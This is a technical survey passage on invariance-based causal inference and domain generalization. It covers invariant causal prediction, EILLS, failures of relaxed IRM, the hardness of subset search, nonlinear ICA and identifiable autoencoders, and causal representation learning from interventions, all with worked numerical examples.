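*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a statistical procedure for comparing subsets. The procedure assumes that the target Y is a linear function of some set of variables S* plus an error independent of those variables, with the same coefficients and error distribution in every environment. In a linear causal model without hidden common causes, the direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if no intervention acts on Y itself. Interventions may change any of the other variables, and the learner does not need to know which.

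Invariant causal prediction (ICP) has three steps:

1. For each subset of variables, including the empty one, test whether a single linear model with a single error distribution fits all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Return only the variables that belong to every subset kept.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then S* passes with probability at least 1 − α. When S* passes, the output contains only variables from S*. This guarantee holds for two or more environments, even if the analyst groups the data into environments incorrectly. However, ICP may still miss some or all of the causes.

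In the three-variable case, ICP returns no variables. The hospitals differ only in how tests and length of stay respond to severity, so severity has the same distribution in both. The empty subset therefore passes, which leaves no variable common to all the passing subsets. If the variance of X1 were 2 in hospital 2, the variance of Y would rise from 2 to 3 and the empty subset would fail. Only X1 would then pass, and ICP would return it. Two environments can be enough for ICP, but they have to differ in the causes as well as in the spurious variables.

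Real data can meet this requirement. Peters and colleagues compared yeast gene activity in ordinary cells and in cells where experimenters had disabled some other gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the second group, which rules out the empty subset. The distribution of YMR321C's activity given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, did not differ significantly between the groups.

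### Environment invariant least squares

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, avoid the empty answer by looking for the invariant subset that predicts best. Their method, EILLS, minimizes

Σ_e E_e[(y − β·x)²] + γ · Σ_{j: β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E_e[x_j(y − β·x)])²,

where E_e is the average in environment e. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalizes any covariance between the prediction error and a variable that the predictor uses, separately for each variable and environment. It is zero exactly when β is the least-squares solution on its own variables in every environment. In the three-variable case the penalty is zero both for the empty subset and for X1 with coefficient 1. X1 reduces the squared error from 2 to 1, so EILLS selects it when γ is large.

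The identification condition applies to every subset of variables that includes at least one whose covariance with the true model's noise, averaged over environments, is not zero. The least-squares coefficients for each such subset must differ between at least two environments. Under this condition, Fan and colleagues prove that the true coefficients uniquely minimize the objective once γ exceeds a threshold. Two environments can satisfy the condition for any number of variables.

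Their example shows how it can fail. Let Y have variance 1, half of it due to a cause X1, and let X2 = sY + ε2 be an effect, where ε2 has variance 1. The coefficient of Y on X2 is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 for both s = 2 and s = 1/2. If the two environments have these values of s, X1 and X2 each pass the invariance check on their own, and their squared errors averaged over the two environments are equal. ICP's test would reject X2, because the error variance is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. EILLS allows the error variance to change between environments, so it cannot use this difference.

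Selection is also harder when the two environments are nearly alike. Away from such coincidences, the threshold for γ in this example grows roughly as the square of (s + s′)/(s − s′), where s and s′ are the strengths in the two environments. This ratio is 3 for strengths of 0.6 and 0.3, and 11 for 0.6 and 0.5, so the second pair needs a penalty about 13 times as large. A larger penalty requires more data. When the environments differ enough, the estimation error is of the same order as in ordinary regression without spurious variables.

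Fan and colleagues tested EILLS on simulated data with twelve variables, three of them causes, and two environments that differed in the equations of two variables. Pooled least squares had a squared error near 4 however much data they added, while EILLS had an error of about 0.1 with 200 examples per environment. ICP still missed causes at 1,000 examples, and IRM did only slightly better than pooled least squares. The competing invariance methods had an advantage because Fan and colleagues tuned them using the true coefficients.

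Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, model how the response arises from its causes and how the spurious variables arise from the response. Their conditions for identifying the causes again require that, for each wrong subset, some pair of environments differ in a specified way. Different pairs may rule out different subsets, but one pair can rule out all of them. One condition requires that omitting a cause change the distribution of the unexplained part of the response. This condition fails in the three-variable case for the same reason that ICP returns nothing there. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they do not change the count of two environments.

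### How the relaxed form of IRM misses the digit

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST by Kamath and colleagues also has a finite set of candidates. The label Y, the digit bit and the colour bit each take the values +1 and −1. A representation of the two bits amounts to a grouping of the four possible inputs, and there are 15 possible groupings. Exact IRM requires the expected label in each group to be the same in all environments, and two environments are enough to determine whether a grouping meets this requirement.

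The relaxed, linear form works with a numerical feature φ instead. It requires only that multiplying φ by a constant would not reduce the squared error in any environment:

E_e[(φ − Y)φ] = 0.

Let φ be a when both bits are +1 and b when the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, with opposite signs for the opposite inputs. If the digit bit is wrong 10 percent of the time and the colour bit is wrong with probability q, the condition becomes

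0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b + q(a − b)(1 − 0.8(a + b)) = 0.

The left side is linear in q, so if it is zero for two values of q, it is zero for all of them, and further environments add no constraint. Setting a = b gives two solutions, the constant zero and a = b = 0.8, which uses only the digit. But the last term is also zero when a + b = 1.25, which gives a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the reverse. When the colour is wrong 20 and 25 percent of the time, a = 0.956 and b = 0.294 has the lowest training loss of the four solutions, so the relaxed method selects it, although it depends on colour.

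This feature differs from the expected label in both environments. When the bits agree on +1, the expected label is 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other, so the feature's value of 0.956 is too high in both. When only the digit bit is +1, the expected label is 0.385 and 0.5, so the feature's value of 0.294 is too low in both. These two errors cancel in the relaxed form's single equation.

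Testing each variable separately prevents this cancellation. In the first environment, the prediction error has a covariance of 0.016 with the digit bit and −0.031 with the colour bit, and EILLS would penalize both. Comparing the coefficients of each subset of variables across environments also works. The digit bit alone has a coefficient of 0.8 in both environments, while the coefficient of the colour bit alone falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the coefficients of the two together change from (0.67, 0.28) to (0.71, 0.21). These two environments are therefore enough to identify the digit bit, even though the relaxed form of IRM fails on them.

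### The cost of searching the subsets

A computer can check all of the roughly one million subsets of twenty variables, but not the roughly 10³⁰ subsets of a hundred. Testing the variables one at a time is much faster but can discard the true causes. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + noise, where both causes have variance 1 and their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. If Y is regressed on either cause alone, the coefficient is 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, so a test for equal coefficients across environments would reject each cause. If Y is regressed on both, the coefficients are (1, 1) in both environments, so the pair passes.

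Gu and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They show that even when the learner knows the exact covariances of all variables in two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset has the same coefficients in both, not all of them zero. No algorithm can therefore always solve this problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false but nobody has disproved.

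The proof encodes the logic problem 3SAT in two environments. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "v1 or not v2 or v5". Of the eight ways to set the three terms of a clause, seven satisfy it. For k clauses, the environments have 7k variables, one for each satisfying setting of each clause, plus one extra variable. In the first environment, the variables are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1 for any subset. In the second, two variables conflict, and have covariance 1, if their settings contradict each other or belong to the same clause. The remaining covariances ensure that the coefficients are all 1 again only for a subset that consists of the extra variable and k others, no two of which conflict. Such a subset contains one satisfying setting per clause, and together these settings satisfy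 the whole list.

Each regression in this construction is easy, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding a subset on which the two environments agree. Gu and colleagues show that it remains when:

- the identification condition of EILLS holds, in which case a fast algorithm would solve every NP problem with high probability by a randomized method;
- each variable is correlated with only a few others;
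- an approximate answer is enough. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative error below d^(−ε), for any fixed ε > 0.

In sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods such as the lasso still predict reasonably well when they select the wrong variables. More data would not help with the two-environment problem either, because the learner already knows the covariances exactly. But NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and nothing suggests that hospital records resemble the hard instances, which encode logic problems.

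The hardness theorem of Zhou and colleagues depends on a more specific assumption, that a sparse-recovery problem is intractable. In this problem, Y depends on a set of variables Z through one sparse weighted sum. Research on finding hidden cliques in random graphs motivates the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from the hidden-clique problem. They add one spurious variable to the sparse-recovery data, W = μ_e·Y + noise, where the coefficient μ_e differs between environments.

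A learner can easily detect W by comparing W's covariance with Y in the two environments. Finding the weighted sum in Z would be just as hard with a single environment and no spurious variable. The theorem shows that two sufficiently different environments do not guarantee a fast algorithm, but it is less informative than Gu and colleagues' result about how hard it is to compare environments. In simulations with 20 variables, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

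### Structure that makes the search fast

If the true causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, testing each variable on its own is enough. Gu and colleagues use this in an estimator that minimizes half the average squared error plus γ·Σ_j w_j|β_j|, where w_j measures how much the coefficient of variable j varies between environments when it is the only predictor. In the three-variable case, the weights are 0, 1/6 and 5/12. Gu and colleagues print 1/4 for the last weight, which does not match their equations. When γ is at least 3.5, the estimator uses only X1. With smaller values, it keeps some of the spurious variables, which can improve predictions if the new environment resembles the old ones.

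A more general version tests all subsets of up to k variables. It succeeds if each cause belongs to some invariant subset of at most k variables, for example when the causes form uncorrelated groups of at most k. With 100 variables and k = 2, it tests 5,050 subsets. Single-variable tests also work when no intervention affects the causes of Y or anything upstream of them, because the joint distribution of Y and its causes then stays the same. The new estimator handles this case easily, but ICP returns nothing.

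Gu and colleagues tried k = 2 on daily stock returns, using two 100-day periods as training environments. In the worst of four later periods, their predictor explained 13 percent of the variance in the returns of American Tower, a real-estate company. The best of four competing methods explained 5 percent, and the other three did worse than always predicting zero. Gu and colleagues used another 200 days to choose γ, so the result depended on more than two environments.

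Earlier methods gain speed by restricting how environments differ. Suppose every equation stays the same and each environment only adds independent random shifts to the variables other than Y. The covariance between each variable and the noise in Y is then equal in both environments. It cancels when one environment is subtracted from the other, which leaves

(Σ_1 − Σ_2)β = u_1 − u_2,

where Σ_e is the covariance matrix of the variables and u_e lists their covariances with Y. If Σ_1 − Σ_2 is invertible, two environments determine β through one system of linear equations, with no search over subsets. The three-variable case violates this assumption, because the hospitals differ in how strongly X2 and X3 respond to Y.

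Zhou and colleagues list similar conditions for fast recovery. One is that some matrix comparing environments has a gap between the eigenvalues of invariant and spurious directions, the structure ISR-Cov uses. Another is that the invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment. A third is sparsity, but their own hard examples have a sparse solution, so sparsity helps only if very few variables are relevant.

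## Nonlinear mixing and exponential-family latent variables

In a photograph, the mixing is a nonlinear function x = f(z) of the latent variables z, which are hidden quantities such as an animal's shape or the colour of the ground. When a cow turns its head or the sun sets, the pixels change in ways that no fixed matrix describes. Photographs fit neither the linear models, which treat an input as a weighted sum of hidden features, nor the subset methods, which treat it as a list of variables that already have a meaning.

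Under nonlinear mixing, IRM can fail even with far more than d_s + 1 environments. Methods that model the whole input distribution have guarantees, but most need a number of environments proportional to the number of latent variables.

### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover independent latent variables from mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that a single distribution does not determine these variables when the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains why. For any two observed variables x1 and x2, there is a function g(x1, x2) that is independent of x1. One choice is the probability that the second variable is at most x2, given the value of x1. This probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever x1 is. The variables x1 and g are therefore independent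 and determine x1 and x2, just as the true latent variables do, so independence alone cannot rule out treating an observed variable, such as a single pixel, as a latent variable.

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes two ways to add the missing information. The more common one uses an extra observed variable, such as the environment, that changes the distribution of the latent variables. The other restricts the mixing, for example by requiring the columns of its Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) to be perpendicular. This requirement rules out the construction above, but nobody has proved that it is enough by itself to identify the latent variables.

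### How IRM fails

Rosenfeld and colleagues keep the Gaussian features of their linear model but allow any mixing that loses no information. They construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but uses spurious features almost everywhere else.

The construction uses the fact that a point drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost always lies at about the same distance from the mean. This distance is close to √d_s if every spurious feature has variance 1. The construction places a ball of radius √(ε·d_s), with ε somewhat above 1, around each spurious class mean in the training environments. The representation contains only the invariant features inside the balls and adds the spurious features outside them. The classifier on top is the one ERM would choose for all the features.

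The fraction of training inputs outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_s · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

For a hundred spurious dimensions and ε = 2, this is about four in a million. On all other training inputs, the predictor matches the optimal invariant predictor. The IRMv1 penalty is of order p², multiplied by a term that grows with d_s and the size of the class means. Using the spurious features on the few inputs outside the balls usually lowers the loss by an amount roughly proportional to p. When p is small, this gain exceeds the penalty unless the penalty's weight is very large.

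The balls may be in the wrong place for a new environment. Ten training environments with two classes give 20 balls. Suppose the new spurious class mean is at least 19 standard deviations from the centre of every ball, an average of only 1.9 per dimension. The geometric argument in the proof then implies that at most about twelve in a million new inputs fall inside a ball, although the theorem states a looser bound. The predictor behaves like ERM on all inputs outside the balls.

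The theorem adds two conditions for the most severe failure. ERM's classifier of the spurious features must work reasonably well in every training environment, and the new class mean must be a sufficiently large combination of the training means with their signs reversed. The predictor is then wrong on at least about 97.5 percent of new inputs, minus the small fraction inside the balls.

Additional training environments help only by adding balls. If the spurious means vary between environments with a standard deviation of 2 per dimension, a typical new mean is 28 standard deviations from any given training mean. The chance that a given training environment has a ball centre within 19 standard deviations of the new mean is less than 1 in 50,000, so even ten thousand training environments would leave most new environments uncovered.

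The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. To do so, a network would have to learn to switch its features on and off at the edges of the balls, where there are almost no training examples. Still, the theorem shows that the IRM objective doesn't exclude this behaviour, and that no number of environments like d_s + 1 can be enough without further assumptions about f or the learned representation.

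### Identifiable variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder uses one neural network to infer latent variables from an input and another to reconstruct the input from them. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues proved that a version of this model recovers the true latent variables if their distribution changes enough with an observed variable u. In domain generalization, u is the environment.

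Their model is x = f(z) plus independent noise, where f is injective, so different latent values never produce the same noise-free input. Within an environment, the n latent variables are independent, and each has a distribution from an exponential family:

p(z_i | u) = Q_i(z_i) · exp(Σ_j T_ij(z_i)·λ_ij(u)) / Z_i(u), with j running from 1 to k.

The sufficient statistics T_ij determine how the density can change. The natural parameters λ_ij are their weights, and only these depend on the environment. Q_i is a fixed factor, and Z_i(u) makes the total probability 1. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the statistics are z and z², and the natural parameters are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), so k = 2.

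The theorem requires nk + 1 environments, numbered from 0 to nk. Let λ(u) be the list of all nk natural parameters in environment u. The differences λ(u_l) − λ(u_0), for l from 1 to nk, form the columns of a square matrix L, which must be invertible. The theorem also has technical conditions on the noise and on the smoothness of the statistics.

The proof compares two models that give the same distribution of inputs in every environment:

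1. Remove the noise. Dividing the Fourier transform of each input distribution by that of the noise shows that the two models also agree on the distribution of f(z).
2. Write the log density of f(z) in terms of the latent variables. It equals the log density of z plus a term from the Jacobian of f, which accounts for how the mixing stretches space.
3. Subtract the equation for environment 0 from the equation for each other environment. The Jacobian term and the fixed factors Q_i are the same in all environments, so they cancel.
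4. Stack the nk remaining equations. They have the form LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b, where the tildes mark the second model and b is a constant vector.
5. Multiply by the inverse of Lᵀ. This gives T(z) = A·T̃(z̃) + c for some matrix A and vector c.

Step 3 resembles the subtraction in ISR-Mean, where the invariant features' contribution to the class means cancels. L is invertible exactly when the nk + 1 vectors λ(u) are affinely independent, and ISR-Mean requires the same of d_s + 1 spurious class means. If the latent variables are Gaussian with variance 1 and only their means change, the natural parameters are the means.

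With at least two statistics per latent variable and some extra smoothness, the matrix A cannot mix different variables. The learner then recovers each latent variable separately, up to reordering and a one-variable transformation such as a change of scale. For ten Gaussian latent variables with changing means and variances, nk is 20 and the theorem requires 21 environments, while a hundred such variables require 201.

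If only the means of ten Gaussians change, k is 1 and 11 environments are enough for step 5. However, the learner then recovers the latent variables only up to an unknown linear mixing, because rotating independent Gaussians with equal variances gives other independent Gaussians whose means also shift. This is still useful, since it turns a nonlinear problem into the kind that ISR can solve.

The theorem requires the distribution of every latent variable to change across environments, which is a serious limitation for domain generalization. If an animal's shape had the same distribution in every country, the natural parameters of that distribution would never change, so L would contain rows of zeros and would not be invertible, however many countries were included.

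### Invariant causal representation learning

Adding the label to u can solve this problem, because an animal's shape differs between cows and camels even if it doesn't differ between countries. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with a method called iCaRL, which identifies the latent variables, selects the direct causes of the label, and fits a classifier to them. The conference version appeared in 2022 as *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

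Once u includes the label, the latent variables can no longer be assumed independent. Suppose old age and exposure to a pollutant both cause a disease. Patients who are ill but were never exposed are then more likely to be old than ill patients who were exposed, even if age and exposure are unrelated in the population. Lu and colleagues therefore use a more general exponential family. It includes at least two statistics for each latent variable, plus the outputs of a neural network that takes all the latent variables as input and can represent dependence between them.

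The theorem by Lu and colleagues requires K + 1 distinct pairs of a label and an environment, where K is the total number of statistics, including the network's outputs. The matrix of parameter differences between pairs must also be invertible. With ten latent variables, two statistics for each, and a single network output, the theorem requires 22 pairs, which means at least 11 environments if the label is binary. They point out that one environment could be enough if the label takes sufficiently many values.

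Having enough pairs does not guarantee that the matrix is invertible. Suppose the label is binary and an invariant feature has the same distribution within each class in every environment, as in the linear Gaussian model. The feature's natural parameters then take only two values, one for each class. Their differences all lie along one line, but the feature has at least two parameters, so the matrix is never invertible. The theorem therefore covers binary classification only if the distributions of the invariant features within each class also change between environments, as the distribution of age did in the example of the two hospitals. ICP also needed environments that differ in the causes of the label.

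iCaRL selects the causes of the label by testing every pair of latent variables for dependence, first overall and then among examples with the same label. It keeps a pair if fixing the label makes the two variables more dependent, as with age and exposure. Fixing the label usually makes an effect of the label less dependent on other variables.

The selection rule can fail when the causes are already correlated, which the model allows. In the earlier example, where the label is Y = X1 + X2 + noise, the two causes had variance 1 and, in one environment, a correlation of 0.5. If the noise also has variance 1, their correlation among examples with the same Y is −0.14. Conditioning on Y weakens their dependence, so the rule would miss both causes.

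To classify an input from a new environment, iCaRL searches for the latent values that best reproduce it through the learned mixing, then applies the classifier to the selected causes. Lu and colleagues claim that, with unlimited data, the resulting predictor is optimal in all environments that share the mixing and the relation between the causes and the label.

The experiments give limited support for the theory. In one simulation, a random neural network turned one cause and one effect of Y into ten observed variables. The scale of the noise in the effect was 0.2 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 100 in the test environment. The mean squared test error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL. However, Y had variance 1, so always predicting its average would have given an error of about 1. When the mixing was linear, the error was about 1 for iCaRL and rounded to 0.00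 for ERM and IRM.

On Colored MNIST, iCaRL reached 68.8 percent test accuracy, compared with 62.8 percent for IRM and 71.4 percent for ERM on grey images. The model had ten latent variables, for which the theorem requires at least 22 environment-label pairs. Two environments and a binary label supply only four, so the theorem doesn't explain this result.

### Recovering only the latent variables that shift

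A learner may not need to recover every latent variable separately. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, divide the latent variables into those whose distribution changes between environments and those whose distribution stays the same. Their theory uses no labels, so "invariant" here describes a variable's own distribution rather than its relation to the label. If one hospital had older patients, age would count as a shifting variable even if its relation to illness were the same everywhere. The setting is domain adaptation rather than domain generalization.

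Their theorem needs 2d_s + 1 environments, where d_s is the number of latent variables that shift. If three of ten latent variables shift, seven environments are enough. The theorem doesn't require the latent variables to follow an exponential family, but it still assumes that they are independent within each environment. It uses the first and second derivatives of each log density instead of natural parameters, and the differences in these derivatives between environments must be linearly independent at every value of the shifting variables. In the Gaussian case, this is the earlier condition restricted to the variables that shift.

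A latent variable with only two different distributions across all environments does not meet the condition, because it supplies one independent difference and the condition requires two. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) studies environments that arrive one after another and may repeat earlier distributions. One of its tests includes a latent variable with three different distributions, the smallest number that can meet the condition.

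*Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of environments required to d_s + 1 by recovering the shifting variables only as a group. In the photographs, the learner could identify which information belongs to the background but could not separate grass from fences.

The lower count comes from a simpler derivative. Let ĉ be one of the variables that the learned model treats as invariant, and let q_i be the log density of the shifting latent variable z_i. Differentiating the log density of the inputs with respect to ĉ and subtracting environment 0 leaves, for each other environment l,

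Σ_i [q_i′(z_i, u_l) − q_i′(z_i, u_0)] · ∂z_i/∂ĉ = 0.

The sum has one term for each of the d_s shifting variables. With d_s independent equations, every ∂z_i/∂ĉ must be zero, so the true shifting variables depend only on the learned shifting variables. Separating the true shifting variables from each other requires second derivatives, which add another d_s unknowns.

Neither count covers the invariant variables. For these, Kong and colleagues rely on a condition called domain variability, which Li and colleagues restate. Under this condition, if a set of latent values has positive probability and is not defined by the invariant variables alone, its probability must differ between at least two environments.

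Taken literally, this condition cannot be met. Suppose c is an invariant variable, symmetric around zero and independent of a shifting variable s. The set in which c is positive when s is negative, and negative otherwise, has probability one half whatever the distribution of s, so its probability is the same in every environment.

The conclusion can also be false. Let c1 and c2 be two invariant variables with independent standard normal distributions, and rotate the point (c1, c2) by an angle that depends on s. The rotated pair has the same distribution as the original and is still independent of s. A model that uses the rotated pair fits the unlabelled data from every environment perfectly, although its "invariant" variables are computed partly from the background.

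This error can often be detected using labels. If c1 has different means for cows and camels, the rotation makes the class means depend on the background, and these means generally change from one country to another. Matching distributions within each class would then rule out the rotated variables. The failure matters less in Li and colleagues' theory, which uses domain variability only for variables unrelated to the label.

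Li and colleagues also give a version that uses labels. There must be more combinations of environment and label than latent variables that depend on the environment, the label or both. With ten classes and a hundred latent variables that depend on both, 11 environments are enough, the same number as for ISR-Multiclass. But the independence condition again limits how many variables can depend on the label alone. There must be fewer of them than classes, so a binary label allows only one.

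### Constant counts from restrictions on the mixing

Some recent theorems require only a few environments, regardless of the number of latent variables. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) proves that two sufficiently different environments can reveal which variables cause which, even when the causal relations are nonlinear. Its main assumption is that the noise in each variable is Gaussian.

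Montagna and Locatello (2026) remove the Gaussian assumption in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*. They use three environments, a base environment and two others, and also recover the causal equations and the noise terms, which are the latent variables. Each observed variable x_i is a function of its observed causes and its own noise s_i, and the causal graph has no cycles.

The argument again cancels the Jacobian term by subtracting log densities, then cancels another factor by division. For example, exposure to a pollutant might be x1 = s1 and severity of illness x2 = x1 + s2. Both noise terms are standard normal in the base environment. Their means are 2 and 1 in the second environment, and their variances are 2 and 4 in the third. We subtract the log density of each of these two environments from that of the base environment, then differentiate each difference with respect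 to x1 and x2.

| | First environment | Second environment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative in x1 (exposure) | −1 | −s1/2 + 3·s2/4 | 4/(2·s1 − 3·s2) |
| Derivative in x2 (severity) | −1 | −3·s2/4 | 4/(3·s2) |

The ratio for severity depends only on s2, so it is independent of exposure. The ratio for exposure depends on both noise terms and is related to severity. This difference shows that exposure comes before severity in the causal order. If the equation for x2 were nonlinear, each derivative in x2 would contain an extra factor, but that factor would be the same in both environments and would cancel in the ratio.

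This works because the mixing is triangular. Some variable causes no others, and its ratio depends on a single noise term. In an unrestricted mixture such as a photograph, every pixel may depend on every latent variable, so there is no such variable to start from. The theorem also assumes no hidden common causes and that every noise term shifts, including the one in the equation for the label. The label's distribution given its causes therefore changes, even though the function that relates them stays fixed.

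Assumptions about the mixing function f can also keep the required number of environments constant. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues assume that f is an invertible ReLU or leaky ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, and that the latent variables follow a Gaussian mixture. The pooled distribution of the inputs then determines the latent variables up to a linear transformation, without environment labels.

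This result could be combined with the linear methods. In the linear Gaussian model, the features are Gaussian within each class and environment, so the pooled data form a mixture of Gaussians. If f is an invertible network of this kind, a learner with unlimited data could reduce the nonlinear mixing to a linear one. ISR-Cov could then find the invariant features from two environments whose spurious variances differ. Likewise, under the smoothed covariance assumption, IFM would still need only a logarithmic number of environments. None of the nonlinear theorems described here gives a logarithmic count.

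The table compares the theorems in a case where all ten latent variables shift. The figures in the first three rows assume two statistics or two derivatives per variable.

| Theorem | What the learner recovers | Number required |
|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Each latent variable | 21 environments |
| Lu and colleagues | Each latent variable, with dependence allowed | At least 22 label–environment pairs |
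| Kong and colleagues | Each shifting variable | 21 environments |
| Li and colleagues | The shifting variables as a group | 11 environments |
| Montagna and Locatello | Causal equations and noise terms | 3 environments |
| Kivva and colleagues | The latent variables up to a linear mixing | 1 pooled distribution |

Montagna and Locatello write that the number of environments for ICA necessarily grows linearly. The ICA theorems in the table prove only that a linear number is enough under their conditions, and the last row shows that stronger assumptions about the mixing can replace environments. Sparsity can also replace them, as in *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (2025), which uses differences in which observed variables each latent variable affects. Extra measurements can supply these differences when there are too few. The latent variables must still be independent given u.

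### Inputs that training almost never contains

All these theorems assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the main earlier results with auxiliary variables, including the identifiable autoencoder, do not establish how many examples are enough.

The gap matters more here than in the linear models because a nonlinear mixing can behave differently in each region. A linear mixing is the same matrix everywhere, so examples from one region show how it acts in all others. Kong and colleagues and Li and colleagues assume that every latent value has positive density, so with unlimited data even the rarest inputs eventually appear. With a real data set, a new environment 19 standard deviations from the training means would consist almost entirely of inputs unlike any in training. The learned inverse of f would have to extrapolate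 to them, and identifiability does not guarantee that a network trained on a finite sample will do so accurately.

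## Environments made by interventions on latent causes

Most of the theorems on nonlinear mixing treat the latent variables as independent within an environment. In practice they often affect one another, as when exposure to a pollutant affects the severity of an illness. Causal representation learning allows for this by assuming that the latent variables form a causal graph. It also assumes that each environment changes how one or more of them arise, and it aims to recover both the variables and the graph. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as more demanding than ordinary disentanglement, because causal variables need not be independent.

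Most results require at least one environment per latent variable. A few need only logarithmically many, but they assume that an experimenter can hold several latent variables constant at once.

### Types of intervention

In a causal graph, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each latent variable z_i has a mechanism, a function that computes z_i from its direct causes and an independent noise term. The learner observes only x = f(z), and the mixing function f is the same in every environment. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of some latent variables, called its targets, and leaves the others unchanged.

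Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, distinguish three types, from most to least general:

- A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its direct causes. For example, a treatment might halve the effect of exposure on severity.
- A perfect intervention, which many papers call a hard one, removes this dependence, but the variable still varies at random.
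- A do-intervention sets the variable to a constant.

A single-node intervention targets one latent variable, and a multi-node intervention targets several. In most of the theorems, the learner is given the environment each example comes from but not the latent variables targeted in that environment. Full recovery means identifying every latent variable up to reordering and rescaling, since the data cannot determine the names or units of unobserved quantities.

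### Two latent variables worked through

Let z1 be exposure and z2 be severity. At baseline, z1 = ε1 and z2 = z1 + ε2, where the noise terms ε1 and ε2 are independent with variance 1. The learner receives two measurements, x1 = z1 + z2 and x2 = z1 + 2·z2.

In a linear model, the inverse covariance matrix Θ of the measurements x is useful because xᵀΘx equals the sum of the squared noise terms, each divided by its variance. Each mechanism contributes one term, so a single-node intervention changes only the term for the mechanism it targets.

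| Environment | Change | xᵀΘx | Rows of Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | z1² + (z2 − z1)² | (13, −8), (−8, 5) |
| 1 | Exposure has variance 1/2 | 2·z1² + (z2 − z1)² | (17, −10), (−10, 6) |
| 2 | Severity no longer depends on exposure | z1² + z2² | (5, −3), (−3, 2) |

Subtracting the baseline matrix from environment 1's matrix cancels the mechanism for severity and leaves a matrix with rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). This is the outer product of the vector (2, −1) with itself, so the target is 2·x1 − x2, which equals z1.

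For environment 2, the difference has rows (−8, 5) and (5, −3) and rank 2. Squires and colleagues prove that the rank is 1 if the target has no latent causes and 2 if it has any, so the learner can tell that exposure comes first. In environment 2, exposure no longer affects severity, so severity must be the combination of measurements that is uncorrelated with 2·x1 − x2. That combination is x2 − x1, which equals z2. Regressing it on exposure in the baseline data gives a slope of 1, the true causal effect.

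Both interventions are necessary here. Without environment 2, a model with two unrelated latent variables, 2·x1 − x2 and 2·x2 − 3·x1, fits the data equally well. The second variable is the noise in severity, which cannot be distinguished from severity itself unless the mechanism for severity changes.

The algorithm of Squires and colleagues starts with the differences of rank 1 and works down the graph, projecting out the variables it has already found. When the mixing and the mechanisms are both linear, a baseline environment and one perfect intervention on each of the n latent variables are sufficient. In the worst case, n single-node interventions are also necessary. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the sufficient condition to cases with more latent variables than measurements, but there the noise must be non-Gaussian because covariances alone are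 not enough.

Soft interventions give less information about the latent variables than hard ones. Suppose environment 2 doubled the effect of exposure on severity instead of removing it. The learner could still find exposure, but severity plus any multiple of exposure would fit the data as well as severity. With one soft intervention per latent variable, Squires and colleagues recover only which variables are upstream of which, without distinguishing direct from indirect effects.

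The method may need a lot of data. In simulations with five latent variables and ten measurements, Squires and colleagues used between 2,500 and 250,000 examples, and the errors shrank steadily as the number of examples grew. They also fitted a model to gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells and tested whether the method could recover that model from simulated data. The fitted effects were weaker, so they used between one million and 100 million examples.

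### Nonlinear mixing

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same number of environments, one perfect intervention per latent variable plus a baseline, is enough for any smooth mixing that loses no information, provided that the latent variables follow a linear Gaussian model. For a hundred latent variables, that is 101 environments, compared with 201 for the identifiable autoencoder, which lets the means and variances of all latent variables change at once.

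The proof subtracts the log density of the inputs at baseline from their log density in another environment. This cancels the Jacobian term, as in nonlinear ICA, and leaves the quadratic expression from the linear case, evaluated at the unknown latent variables. The expression has rank 1 or 2, which restricts the shape of the surfaces on which it is constant. Buchholz and colleagues use these shapes to show that the mixing is determined up to a linear map, after which the linear theory applies. They also show that n − 2 interventions are too few to determine the mixing even up to a linear map.

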